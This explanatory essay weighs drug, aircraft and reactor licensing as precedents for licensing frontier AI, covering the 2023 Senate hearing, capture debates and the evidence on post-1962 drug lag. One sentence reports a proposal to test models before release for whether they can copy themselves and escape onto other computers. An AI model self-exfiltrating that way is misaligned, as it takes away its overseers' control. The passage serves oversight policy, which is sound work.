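# Licensing in aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power as precedents for frontier AI oversight

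## Licensing regimes and the argument that they are precedents for AI

A licence is a government's permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. In the United States, a company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it sells a new medicine, a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it delivers an airliner of a new design, and a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before it builds or runs a power reactor. Most rich democracies have agencies that do similar work. Since 2023, some researchers, legislators and AI companies have proposed that governments also require licences for frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Opponents expect such licences to concentrate power and slow useful technology. Both sides cite the history of drug, aircraft and reactor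 licensing as evidence.

### Kinds of licence, and two alternatives

The word "licence" covers quite different arrangements. Under approval regulation, a firm must test its product, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may sell or use it. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and Carson Ezell (2024) define it as a combination of "experimental minima" and a government licence that depends at least partly on the experiments. For example, the manufacturer of a new blood-pressure pill gives it to volunteers and patients in a series of trials, submits the data, and may not sell the pill until the regulator approves it.

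Safety certification is an official finding that a product or operator meets a safety standard, and every applicant who meets the standard is certified. In a driving test, for example, the examiner judges how the candidate drives, regardless of how many drivers the town already has. Under economic entry licensing, officials consider whether the market already has enough suppliers. A city that caps its taxis can turn away a careful driver with a sound car because it thinks it has enough cabs. The cap protects existing cab owners by design, whereas a driving test protects them only if it is needlessly hard or expensive.

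Two other tools, registration and liability, don't require the government's permission. Registration lets the government know who is doing something and where. Anyone who opens a café in Britain, for example, must register it with the local council, which cannot refuse but then knows where to send its food inspectors. Liability applies after harm has occurred. At a May 2023 hearing on AI, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Senator Lindsey Graham gave the example of a ladder, whose buyer can sue the people who made it if it doesn't work. Nobody had to approve the ladder, but the prospect of a lawsuit may have made its maker more careful.

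*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues) examines disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as separate tools for AI. It helps to keep them apart, but a scheme called registration can be much closer to licensing. The US Federal Select Agent Program, which *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) cites as a precedent, requires most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens or toxins to "register". They must also carry out security assessments, follow handling rules and admit inspectors.

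### The debate since 2023

Proposals for an "FDA for AI" predate ChatGPT. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, dates them to 2017 and includes among them the legal scholar Andrew Tutt's "An FDA for Algorithms". Tutt argued that complex drugs resemble opaque algorithms, and that the FDA met strong resistance at every stage before it became an established part of American government.

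The idea reached a far larger audience through the May 2023 hearing. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested in his opening statement that the government combine licensing and testing for models above a capability threshold. When Senator John Kennedy pressed him for plain rules, Altman listed three. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale and could revoke the licence. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, for instance on whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers. Independent experts would then audit compliance. Altman had in mind systems approaching artificial general intelligence, not the models of the day, and he asked the senators to leave room for start-ups, researchers and open-source projects below the threshold.

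Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of the industry, asked for a safety review like the FDA's before a company releases a product to 100 million people, and for an agency that could recall products afterwards. In written answers published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2023), he compared the review to clinical trials. He also wanted licensing so that liability could be traced, which would support lawsuits rather than replace them. The nuclear comparison came from the senators. Graham observed that nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear power plant, and when Senator Peter Welch said that an AI system should need a licence as a reactor does, Altman called it "a great analogy".

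Many in the room agreed, but not all. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI through existing agencies. Senator Josh Hawley distrusted agencies altogether because, he said, they "usually get captured" by the industries they oversee. He proposed a federal right to sue AI companies. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more, but Hawley thought the threat of lawsuits would do much to restrain the companies.

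Two months later Anderljung and colleagues made the fullest early case for licensing. They pointed out that governments commonly require permission in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, and that firms in these industries typically must also report to the government and follow safety rules. They distinguished two possible licences for AI. A deployment licence would let a developer release a model widely once it had shown compliance with safety standards, much as a drug company may sell only what it has properly tested. A development licence would apply earlier, before or during training, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use unreleased models internally. They acknowledged that the development licence has fewer precedents, and cited the pathogen programme and the special certificates that the FAA requires for experimental aircraft.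 They thought that licensing the systems of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk, and proposed it only for models that could cause large-scale harm.

Howard (2023) replied within days in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, arguing that licensing development would create the danger it was meant to avert. He reasoned that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose device, such as a computer or a pen, will never do harm, so a regulator who insists on safe models must keep the public away from them and allow only a narrow service such as a chat window. People inside the licensed companies would still have the full model, which would give them a large advantage over everyone else, including governments. Newcomers would need permission to build anything as good as the current best models, and Howard thought the board granting that permission might become the most powerful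 group in the world. He preferred rules on high-risk uses, liability for those who misuse a model, and compulsory disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

In his first step, Howard expects more of a regulator than existing regulators attempt. The FDA approves painkillers that some people will abuse, and the FAA certifies aircraft that a hijacker could fly into a building. Their approval means the risk is acceptable under stated conditions. But Howard's point about power does not depend on that step and is harder to dismiss.

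In the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023), written soon after the hearing, Thierer and Chilson worried as much about the state as about the companies. They noted that no American agency has ever overseen software or computers as such. Courts, consumer protection law and rules for particular applications have governed them instead. They argued that an agency with authority over every use of AI would have to make policy for transport, policing, music and games, and would become a "shadow legislator". They preferred to expand existing agencies' powers where a specific application leaves a gap. AI Now, which shares few of their political views, worried that an FDA-style regime could decay into "check-box certification" and create openings for regulatory capture.

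Positions have since shifted. Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 and, as Fortune (2025) reported, stressed that ill-considered regulation must not slow American AI down. Researchers, meanwhile, developed the licensing proposal in more detail. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes a scheme in which the largest AI projects must pass one check before large-scale training and another before deployment. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls the FAA, FDA and NRC procedures "tested frameworks" for an AI licence but warns that the First Amendment may limit such a licence. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, proposed a broadly similar regulator in 2026. The Trump administration initially rejected such ideas but, according to Lawfare, was later reportedly planning to vet frontier models before their release.

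### Three claims inside one argument

The argument that AI should be licensed because aircraft, drugs and reactors already are contains three claims. The first is that strict licensing has coexisted with democratic government and competing firms. The second is that licensing made those products safer and that the added safety justified the burden. The third is that frontier models are similar enough to those products for the same lesson to apply to them.

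The coexistence of strict licensing with democracy and competition is the easiest claim to establish, but it proves the least. France, Japan and the United States hold elections and license reactors, and drug companies compete under the FDA. These cases refute the claim that a strict licence must end political freedom or leave a single seller. They are not evidence that licensing does any good. Cities that cap taxi numbers also hold elections, whether or not the caps are useful. A democracy could have dozens of competing drug firms and a regulator that rejects many good medicines and stops few bad ones, while patients die of treatable disease. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the 2023 hearing and favoured regulation, told the witnesses that for every regulatory success one can think of five failures, and he named the FDA as an example. His ratio was rhetorical, but he was questioning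 whether regulation works, and coexistence doesn't answer that question.

The harm that licensing does is hard to see from outside. A regulator can let a harmful or useless product through (false approval) or keep a good one out (false rejection). *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a sequel to the R Street article, argues that regulators are blamed more for false approvals, because everyone knows which officials approved a drug that injures people, while hardly anyone connects the deaths of patients waiting for a drug to the delay. If that is right, a regulator has reason to be too cautious, and a low count of accidents cannot by itself show that a regime was worth having.

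Even if drug approval has saved many lives with only modest drawbacks, the lesson might not apply to frontier AI. A drug company names a disease and a group of patients, so the regulator knows what to measure and in whom, whereas a frontier model has no such list of uses. The sequel also notes that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to go from discovery to registration, while an AI model often stays current for only 10 to 15 months. Carpenter and Ezell, though generally sympathetic to approval regulation, think it fits poorly where the product is hard to define and the possible harms are deeply uncertain.

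Critics who cite other industries as precedents, like advocates who do so, rely on AI resembling those industries. The sequel argues that AI models are not pills, but it also predicts that an AI regulator would repeat the FDA's delays across the whole economy. The less the models resemble pills, the weaker the FDA's delays are as evidence for that prediction. However, Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many of their uses of that history do not need close similarity. A failed nuclear policy can serve as a warning, and it is useful to learn that a successful one would not work for AI. Copying a policy directly, such as the FDA's, requires a closer resemblance than learning from it.

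Howard thinks that control over the most capable AI would confer a kind of power that control over aircraft designs never did. The FAA's long existence in a democracy does not answer his objection, because he denies that the two kinds of control are alike.

### What counts as capture

Much of the dispute over who would gain from an AI licence is about regulatory capture, a term people often use for any rule a large company favours. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its modern form in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). He argued that an industry usually acquires regulation for its own benefit. Firms want the state to use its powers to tax, subsidise, forbid and compel on their behalf, above all to keep rivals out. A few firms with a great deal at stake can organise more easily than millions of customers who each lose a little, many of whom never learn of the rule that costs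 them money.

Stigler's theory explains why capture might be common, but it does not show that any given agency is captured. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Carpenter and the historian David Moss, proposes a stricter test. Under its definition, capture occurs when an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Someone who alleges capture should therefore say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it, and produce evidence that the industry sought the change and plausibly helped to cause it. A rule that happens to favour large firms does not pass this test, though the advantage it gives incumbents may do serious harm whether or not anyone intended it.

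By that standard, most of what people have said about AI and capture is prediction. Thierer and Chilson hold that all agencies tend towards capture, and that AI companies which help to write the first rules would gain from raising their rivals' costs. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) argues more narrowly that Anthropic or OpenAI could absorb the expense of pre-release approval far more easily than a start-up could. This argument about incumbent advantage would hold even if both companies had lobbied against the rule. Altman's request for licensing is consistent with self-interest, but he also told the Senate that the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. Howard objects that the threshold would still catch every newcomer as soon as it began to threaten the leaders. Altman, however, expected few companies to train frontier models in any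 case, because of the resources required. If he was right, a concentrated market would not by itself show that licensing had caused the concentration.

Capture also comes in two forms that call for opposite remedies. An industry may want rules that are costly to meet and so keep competitors out, as when taxi owners lobby to keep a cap on cabs. Or it may want lax regulation that leaves its own members alone, as when a manufacturer persuades inspectors to overlook a defect. Repealing the rule opens the market in the first case but gives the manufacturer all it wanted in the second. At the hearing, Marcus described a mixture of the two, a regime resembling greenwashing that changes nothing about safety while its paperwork shuts out "the little players". Anderljung and colleagues were more concerned with lax regulation. They recommended hiring experts, consulting a wide range of interest groups,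 and making officials wait before they take jobs in the industry, because a regulator that knows much less than the companies must rely on what those companies tell it. Those measures may keep an agency honest, but they do little for a start-up that cannot afford the tests.

### Four questions for each case

The regimes for drugs, aircraft and reactors differ too much for a single verdict, but the same four questions can be put to each:

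- Did safety improve, and did the licence cause the improvement?
- What did the regime delay, or keep from existing at all?
- Who gained in the market, and did they seek the rule that helped them?
- What checked the regulator's power, whether courts, legislators, rival agencies or the press?

The questions about safety and delay test the claim about results. The questions about market gains and checks on power test the claim about coexistence, by a stricter standard than whether elections continue and more than one firm survives. Testing the claim of resemblance requires a separate comparison of the products.

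## The 1962 US drug law and the debate over delayed medicines

Congress built up the FDA's power to keep medicines off the market mainly through laws passed in 1906, 1938 and 1962, the last two of which followed disasters.

### From policing labels to demanding proof

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 outlawed the sale across state lines of medicines whose labels misstated their ingredients or purity. Nobody needed permission to sell a drug, so officials could act only against products already on sale, and court rulings left them few grounds for doing so. Wardell and Lasagna recount this history in *Regulation and Drug Development*, a 1975 book critical of the FDA. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the ban on false statements did not cover claims to cure disease. Congress responded in 1912 by banning therapeutic claims that were both false and fraudulent. Ten years later, in a case about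 a liniment advertised as a cure for tuberculosis, a court decided that a maker who believed in his product had no intent to defraud.

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The company sold the mixture without testing it, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, the company's only offence was to call the product an "elixir", a name reserved for medicines containing ethanol. A bill to replace the 1906 Act had been stalled in Congress for five years, and the public outcry led Congress to pass it.

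The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act required companies to give the FDA evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. But an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected, so a drug could go on sale without the FDA's explicit approval.

Thalidomide tested that arrangement. The German company Chemie Grünenthal introduced it in the 1950s as a sedative, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It went on sale in 46 countries, according to *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis*, and advertisements called it completely safe. Its American licensee, the William S. Merrell Company, applied to the FDA in September 1960. The FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* describes how Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, refused to approve it because there was little clinical evidence, despite intense pressure from the company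 on her and her superiors. By the autumn of 1961, foreign health officials had linked the drug to babies born with severely shortened limbs, of whom there were eventually thousands worldwide. Merrell had distributed the drug to nearly 20,000 Americans without the FDA's knowledge, and the agency identified 17 cases of birth defects in the United States.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about prices. Congress dropped his price controls, but after thalidomide it passed much of the rest of his bill as the Kefauver-Harris amendments of October 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. A new drug could no longer go on sale by default after 60 days, and the FDA had to approve it first. A company also had to submit animal results and a research plan before it tested a drug on people, and most of those people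 had to give informed consent.

Wardell and Lasagna thought thalidomide was a poor argument for the 1962 law. The FDA had kept the drug off the market under the previous law, and they held that the new requirements would not have prevented such a tragedy. They have a point about the requirement to prove effectiveness, since thalidomide was an effective sedative. But the new rules on experimental drugs did address the way thalidomide had reached American patients. Previously, as *Orphans in the Market* explains, a company could distribute an unapproved drug freely to qualified investigators if it labelled the drug as investigational. Wardell and Lasagna themselves credit the new rules with largely ending human trials that followed only skimpy animal testing.

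### What counts as proof

The 1962 law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. Suppose a company has a new drug for stomach ulcers. Some ulcers heal with rest, so a doctor who prescribes the drug and sees most patients recover has learned very little about whether it works. In a controlled trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or to a comparison group given a placebo or the existing treatment. Because the assignment is random, a large difference in healing between the groups is probably due to the drug.

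A useless drug can still do well in a trial by luck. Montazerhodjat and Lo explain in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015) that researchers conventionally set the pass mark so that a useless drug has at most a 2.5% chance of reaching it. They then recruit enough patients to give an effective drug about an 80% chance of passing. The FDA usually expected two such trials. If the trials are independent and a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing each, it will pass both about once in 1,600 attempts.

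Testing usually runs in phases. After animal studies, phase 1 gives the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 tests it on perhaps a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work and what side effects appear. Phase 3 uses large controlled trials, which supply most of the evidence for approval. Approval covers only the disease and patients named in the application. Most candidates fail. In the 1950s about one in three compounds that entered human testing reached the market, and by the 1970s fewer than one in ten did.

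How much proof counts as "substantial" depends partly on who runs the agency. Since 1997 the law has allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence. In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Makary, and the head of its centre for biological products, Prasad, announced that this would become the norm, in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026). The confirmatory evidence can come from animal models, related drugs or records of ordinary medical care. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) describes the draft guidance that followed in June. *One and Done*, by the law firm Gibson Dunn, stresses that the policy changed without any change to the statute. Former senior officials told Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most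 drugs*, that they were worried about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

Officials have long had this kind of latitude. Wardell and Lasagna complained that officials could win an argument with a company by hinting that its other applications might run into trouble.

### Peltzman's estimate of the cost

In "An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation" (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate the cost of the amendments. He counted new chemical entities, drugs whose active compound nobody had marketed before. Companies introduced about 42 a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

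The number of new drugs might have fallen after 1962 even without the amendments, so Peltzman estimated how many would have appeared anyway. He assumed that when patients fill more prescriptions and spend more on doctors, new drugs are worth more to their makers, and companies introduce more of them after a delay. He fitted this relationship to data from 1948 to 1962 and used it to forecast the following years. The forecast stayed high while the actual number fell sharply, and he attributed the entire difference to the amendments.

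According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile, he thought the amendments imposed a net cost on consumers of $300 million to $400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented. He also thought that weaker competition between drugs added $50 million a year to prices, that the cost of developing a drug doubled, and that the share of ineffective drugs among new ones did not fall.

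Peltzman also calculated that a two-year delay to the first effective tuberculosis drugs would have led to 13,000 more American deaths, at a total cost of $2 billion. He estimated that the same delay to a hypothetical drug that gradually cut deaths from heart disease by 10% would have cost $2.5 billion. These figures show how expensive it can be to delay an important drug, but they do not show that the FDA delayed one of that importance.

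Milton Friedman publicised the findings in his *Newsweek* column, but a 1977 Cato Institute essay calls policymakers' reception of such studies "exceedingly chilly". The study had a serious weakness. According to Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), Peltzman's model left out the supply of new drugs. Anything else that made drugs harder to invent after 1962 would therefore have shown up in his results as an effect of the law.

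The fall in new drugs after 1962 may have had causes other than the law. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, argued that the industry had used up its easy discoveries. Antibiotics, tranquillisers and blood-pressure drugs had arrived in quick succession in the 1950s, and scientists poorly understood the diseases that remained. A scientist at Eli Lilly observed that better toxicology had made testing more expensive, and that companies would have adopted it anyway to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and manufacturers. Stanley Lebergott told a Senate subcommittee that even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing", companies would have tried fewer adventurous drugs after 1962.

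### Britain as a comparison

Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, which had been exposed to similar influences but not to the amendments. Britain had a strong research industry and high medical standards, and its scientists read the same journals. Thalidomide had harmed British children, so British doctors had at least as much reason for caution as American ones. In 1963 Britain introduced safety reviews before sale, roughly matching what the United States had required since 1938. It did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971.

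They then compared how many new drugs each country's laboratories discovered and brought to their home market for every million dollars of earlier research spending, adjusted for inflation:

| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If whatever was making drugs harder to find in both countries affected them equally, it explains a threefold fall in the United States but leaves a further halving unexplained.

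A regression gave a similar answer. British productivity had fallen by about 15% a year in the 1960s, and Grabowski and colleagues assumed that American productivity would have fallen at the same rate without the 1962 law. The additional fall in American productivity implied that the law had multiplied the average cost of a new drug by 2.3. Another version measured strictness by how long the FDA took to approve a drug, which rose from seven months before 1962 to 27 months after 1967. By this measure, stricter regulation multiplied the cost by about 1.9. They concluded that the amendments had probably at least doubled the cost of a new drug, which is a slightly stronger claim than their full range of 1.8 to 2.3 supports.

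The method probably understates the law's effect in some respects. Grabowski and colleagues treated the whole British decline as unrelated to regulation, but British companies also developed drugs for the American market, so the amendments raised their costs too, and Britain's own rules became stricter in 1963. The method could also overstate the effect, because they had British figures for only two years before the law. If 1960 and 1961 were unusually good years for American laboratories, the later fall would look steeper than it was. Britain's later experience supports their reading. After it began to require proof of effectiveness in 1971, its productivity fell by more than half, compared with about a quarter in the United States.

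American research productivity was also falling before the law, by roughly 10% a year from 1954 to 1960, though the estimate is imprecise. Research spending grew in those years while the number of new drugs stayed roughly level. An earlier study by Martin Baily attributed part of the decline to exhausted research opportunities, which he measured by the number of drugs recently introduced. When Grabowski and colleagues extended his data, which ended in 1969, through 1974, the effect of this measure became statistically insignificant. That result is stronger evidence against the measure than against the idea that opportunities were running out, because the British decline is still unexplained.

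On these estimates, regulation accounts for more than a third of the rise in the cost of a new drug during the decade after 1962. That is a large effect, but Peltzman made a much stronger claim, that the law accounted for the whole fall in new drugs.

Higher costs also changed who could afford to invent drugs. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977), found that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational firms. This favored incumbents, but it is hard to call it regulatory capture, because the law grew out of hearings that attacked the industry and those firms had not asked for it.

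### The drugs Americans waited for

In *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, the clinical pharmacologist William Wardell (1973) compared, drug by drug, the new medicines that reached each country from 1962 to 1971. His later book with Lasagna gives the full counts. Of 180 new drugs in the fields he studied, 82 had reached both countries by the end of 1971. Britain had 43 of these first, by an average of 2.8 years, the United States had 25 first, by an average of 2.4 years, and 14 arrived in both in the same year. Of the rest, 77 were available only in Britain and 21 only in the United States.

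Some of the gaps mattered a good deal. According to the Cato Institute's *Rx*, the FDA approved no new drug for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while new ones kept appearing in Britain. American doctors could prescribe propranolol, but the FDA did not approve it for angina until 1973 and had still not approved it for high blood pressure in 1975. The United States was the fifty-first country to get rifampin, one of the least toxic of the highly effective tuberculosis drugs. Many American doctors did not know about the missing drugs. When Wardell asked physicians in Rochester, New York, about twelve drugs unavailable in the United States, the average respondent had heard of 1.6 of them.

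Wardell (1974), in *Therapeutic implications of the drug lag*, acknowledged that new drugs had done more harm in Britain, where they were available earlier, than in the United States. Manufacturers withdrew or restricted some of them, including the arthritis drug ibufenac, which damaged the liver. But he thought this harm was very small compared with the harm from established drugs. Wardell and Lasagna cite an American study of more than 6,000 hospital patients in which treatment caused 27 deaths, only two of which involved new or recent drugs. They concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained from its caution.

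That conclusion is plausible but rests on unequal evidence. Britain recorded the adverse reactions that doctors reported, but Wardell admitted that nobody had a comparable way to add up the benefits of new drugs. He relied on trial results and on British specialists' opinions of the drugs they used. Britain also monitored drugs after sale much more closely than the United States did, so his comparison does not isolate the effect of looser approval. He credited Britain's success to the combination of the two. Even so, British monitoring was slow to detect a rise in asthma deaths in the 1960s, which researchers linked to the overuse of inhalers.

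*The drug lag*, an update covering 1977 to 1987, found that Britain still received drugs sooner than the United States, by an average of 1.9 years in both halves of the period. Britain had by then also required proof of effectiveness for years, so that requirement alone cannot explain why Americans waited longer. The way the FDA carried out its reviews probably mattered as well.

### Were the missing drugs worth having?

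The FDA's first defence was that the country had lost nothing important. In 1974 Schmidt said that the number of truly significant new drugs had been fairly stable for 22 years. Grabowski and colleagues replied that most academic lists of important drugs showed a decline, as did at least one earlier ranking by the FDA itself. New drugs' share of sales also fell. Drugs introduced from 1957 to 1961 made up 20% of prescription drug sales at the end of that period, while those introduced from 1967 to 1971 made up 5.5%. If the law had removed only drugs of little value, each remaining drug should have taken a larger share of the market, but the average share fell slightly.

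A review of older drugs seems to support the opposite conclusion. The 1962 law applied the effectiveness standard to every drug the FDA had approved for safety alone since 1938. The agency commissioned the National Academy of Sciences to examine more than 3,400 products, and from 1966 to 1969 thirty panels of six experts judged some 16,000 claims about what the products treated. Only 12% of the drugs proved effective for every claim. After further data, hearings and lawsuits, the FDA concluded that about a third of the drugs were ineffective.

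Peltzman, by contrast, had found that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962, based on the judgments of hospitals, panels advising state welfare agencies, and the American Medical Association (AMA). He also looked at how sales of new drugs grew over time. If doctors had been adopting many useless drugs before 1962, sales of those drugs should have suffered as doctors gained experience with them, but he found no sign of this.

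The disagreement arises partly from counting different things. Peltzman's figure is for new chemical entities, while the official review covered all kinds of products, including new combinations and dosage forms of existing drugs, which before 1962 outnumbered new chemical entities by about seven to one. Most new compounds could have worked even if many of the mixtures made from them did not. The standards also differed, since the FDA removed drugs that lacked substantial evidence of effectiveness, and some of those may have helped patients even though nobody had run a good trial. The review is therefore strong evidence that the old market contained many products of unproven value, but weaker evidence about the compounds that companies stopped developing after 1962.

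It also shows how hard it is to remove a product already on sale. According to the FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, the agency published one of its final decisions in May 2026, on hormone combinations whose case dates from the 1970s. A few cases remain open, including one on amphetamines, and those drugs may stay on the market until the FDA decides.

### Knowledge that the market did not supply

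Compulsory trials can be justified both because they keep bad drugs out and because they produce knowledge that a company may have little reason to pay for. The company loses its product if a trial shows that the drug is useless, and rivals share the benefit if the trial shows that a whole class of drugs works. Individual doctors cannot easily produce this knowledge themselves, because they see too few patients and have no comparison group. Wardell and Lasagna unintentionally provide a good example. They list seven common treatments for stomach ulcers, including antacids, special diets and sedatives, and report that only three had been shown to promote healing.

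This also complicates the estimates of loss. Britain had a four-year lead with clofibrate, a drug that lowers blood fats. Wardell and Lasagna considered this a distinct advantage, provided that the drug prevented vascular disease. A large American trial then failed to support that use in patients who had already had a coronary occlusion. Without trials, it is difficult to know whether patients lost anything by waiting for a drug.

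The FDA credits the 1962 law with making many companies set up programmes of controlled trials for the first time. The agency is not a neutral judge of its own law, but the incentive is clear, since companies now needed that evidence to sell a drug.

Private certification can create that incentive without a government licence. From 1905 an AMA council examined medicines, and the association's journals would advertise only those that met its standards, which came to include effectiveness. Leading companies grudgingly improved their products and their claims. The AMA dropped its seal of acceptance in 1955. Kefauver accused it of wanting more advertising revenue, which did rise afterwards, while Wardell and Lasagna gave more weight to the programme's cost and growing workload. The programme had worked for decades, but it depended on an organisation that earned money from the companies it judged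 and could stop certifying at any time.

### Two errors and one threshold

Peltzman and Wardell both suspected that the FDA rejected or delayed too many drugs. Such a bias would be unsurprising, since the public blames officials more for approving bad drugs than for rejecting good ones. The victims of a wrongful rejection are hard to identify. Kelsey became famous for refusing to approve thalidomide, and one newspaper headline called her the "Heroine" of the FDA. An official who approves a useful drug six months early can expect no such praise.

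The available data also bias decisions toward caution. Wardell and Lasagna argued that medicine could estimate the harm drugs do but not their total benefit, so known hazards would overshadow unknown benefits at every level, from the doctor's surgery to the regulator. The pressure on officials has never been entirely toward caution, however. Critics of the drug lag eventually made delay a public issue, and since 1992 industry fees tied to review deadlines have pushed officials to decide faster.

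*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates how cautious the regulator should be from the harm of approving a useless drug and the harm of rejecting a good one. A 2015 working paper by Montazerhodjat and Lo gives the details. They assume a drug is equally likely to be useless with side effects or to work modestly well. They set the harm of approving a useless drug at 0.07 per patient, on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is death, using American data on injuries caused by medical treatment. The harm per patient of rejecting a good drug is the severity of the disease left untreated, which is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer.

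A trial produces a score, the difference between the treated and untreated groups measured in standard errors, and the drug passes if the score is high enough. The usual pass mark of 1.96 gives a useless drug its 2.5% chance. For a trial of a given size, the pass mark that minimises expected harm is

*pass mark = d/2 − ln(R)/d*

where *d* is the score an effective drug would get on average and *R* is the cost of a false rejection divided by the cost of a false approval. For pancreatic cancer *R* is 0.71/0.07, or about 10. With 1,027 patients in each group, *d* is about 2.83. The formula gives a pass mark of roughly 0.6, so a useless drug would pass about 28% of the time. For prostate cancer *R* is about 0.7, and with 2,414 patients in each group *d* is 4.34. The pass mark rises to about 2.25, and a useless drug would pass only 1.2% of the time.

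The effect is easier to see with 100 useless drugs and 100 good ones for each disease. The last column multiplies each error by its cost per patient and adds them up:

| Disease | Chance that a useless drug passes | Useless drugs approved | Good drugs rejected | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 2.5% (standard) | 2.5 | 19 | 13.8 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 27.9% (best) | 28 | 1 | 2.8 |
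| Prostate cancer | 2.5% (standard) | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2% (best) | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.18 |

For pancreatic cancer, the standard threshold causes almost five times as much harm as the best one, nearly all of it by rejecting drugs that work. For prostate cancer, the standard threshold is slightly too lenient, but this makes little difference. The 2019 version puts the best threshold at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The standard threshold was too strict for 20 of the 25 deadly diseases in the working paper.

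The results depend heavily on the assumptions. If nine useless pancreatic cancer drugs reached the final trial for every good one, instead of equal numbers, the best threshold for a trial of the same size would fall from 28% to about 8.5%. That is still more than three times the standard threshold, so the argument for leniency is weaker but still holds. Severity is also averaged over everyone with the disease, so the 0.05 for prostate cancer greatly understates the severity for a man whose cancer has spread. The harm from side effects is an average too, with no separate allowance for a rare catastrophe like thalidomide.

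If the approval standard were lowered so far that a useless drug had better than a one-in-four chance of approval, companies would also have less reason to abandon weak candidates before the final trial, and a larger share of the drugs reaching that trial would be useless. Doctors would then have more treatments to choose from but would find it harder to tell which ones worked.

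## Faster drug approval since 1992

### Pressure from AIDS patients

Until the 1980s, most complaints about the drug lag came from economists and academic doctors. Then people with AIDS began complaining too. Many expected to die within a year or two, while a typical new drug spent more than two years under FDA review after its trials ended. In *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership*, Fauci, who led the federal institute for infectious diseases, recalls that he thought the rigid rules of researchers and the FDA worked well for other diseases but were ill-suited to HIV, and that the activists knew it.

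The FDA already ran informal programmes that gave some patients drugs still being tested, and activists pushed the agency to formalise these programmes. According to *Unproven stem cell–based interventions and achieving a compromise policy*, a 1987 rule set out how patients could get experimental drugs outside a trial, and a 1988 initiative allowed faster approval of drugs for conditions such as AIDS. A "parallel track" for patients who could not join trials followed in 1990. In 1988 more than 1,000 people protested outside the FDA's headquarters. *Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context* credits the activist group ACT UP with changes that shortened approval by two years or more.

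Officials could no longer overlook the victims of delay, some of whom were outside the building with placards.

### Approval on surrogate endpoints

A trial that measures whether patients live longer can take years. In December 1992 the FDA introduced accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement used in place of survival or health. For AIDS drugs this was often the CD4 count, the number of immune cells of a type that HIV destroys. The count can rise within months of treatment. *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint* explains that accelerated approval requires a surrogate "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, while full approval requires one known to predict it. After accelerated approval, the company must confirm the benefit while it sells the drug.

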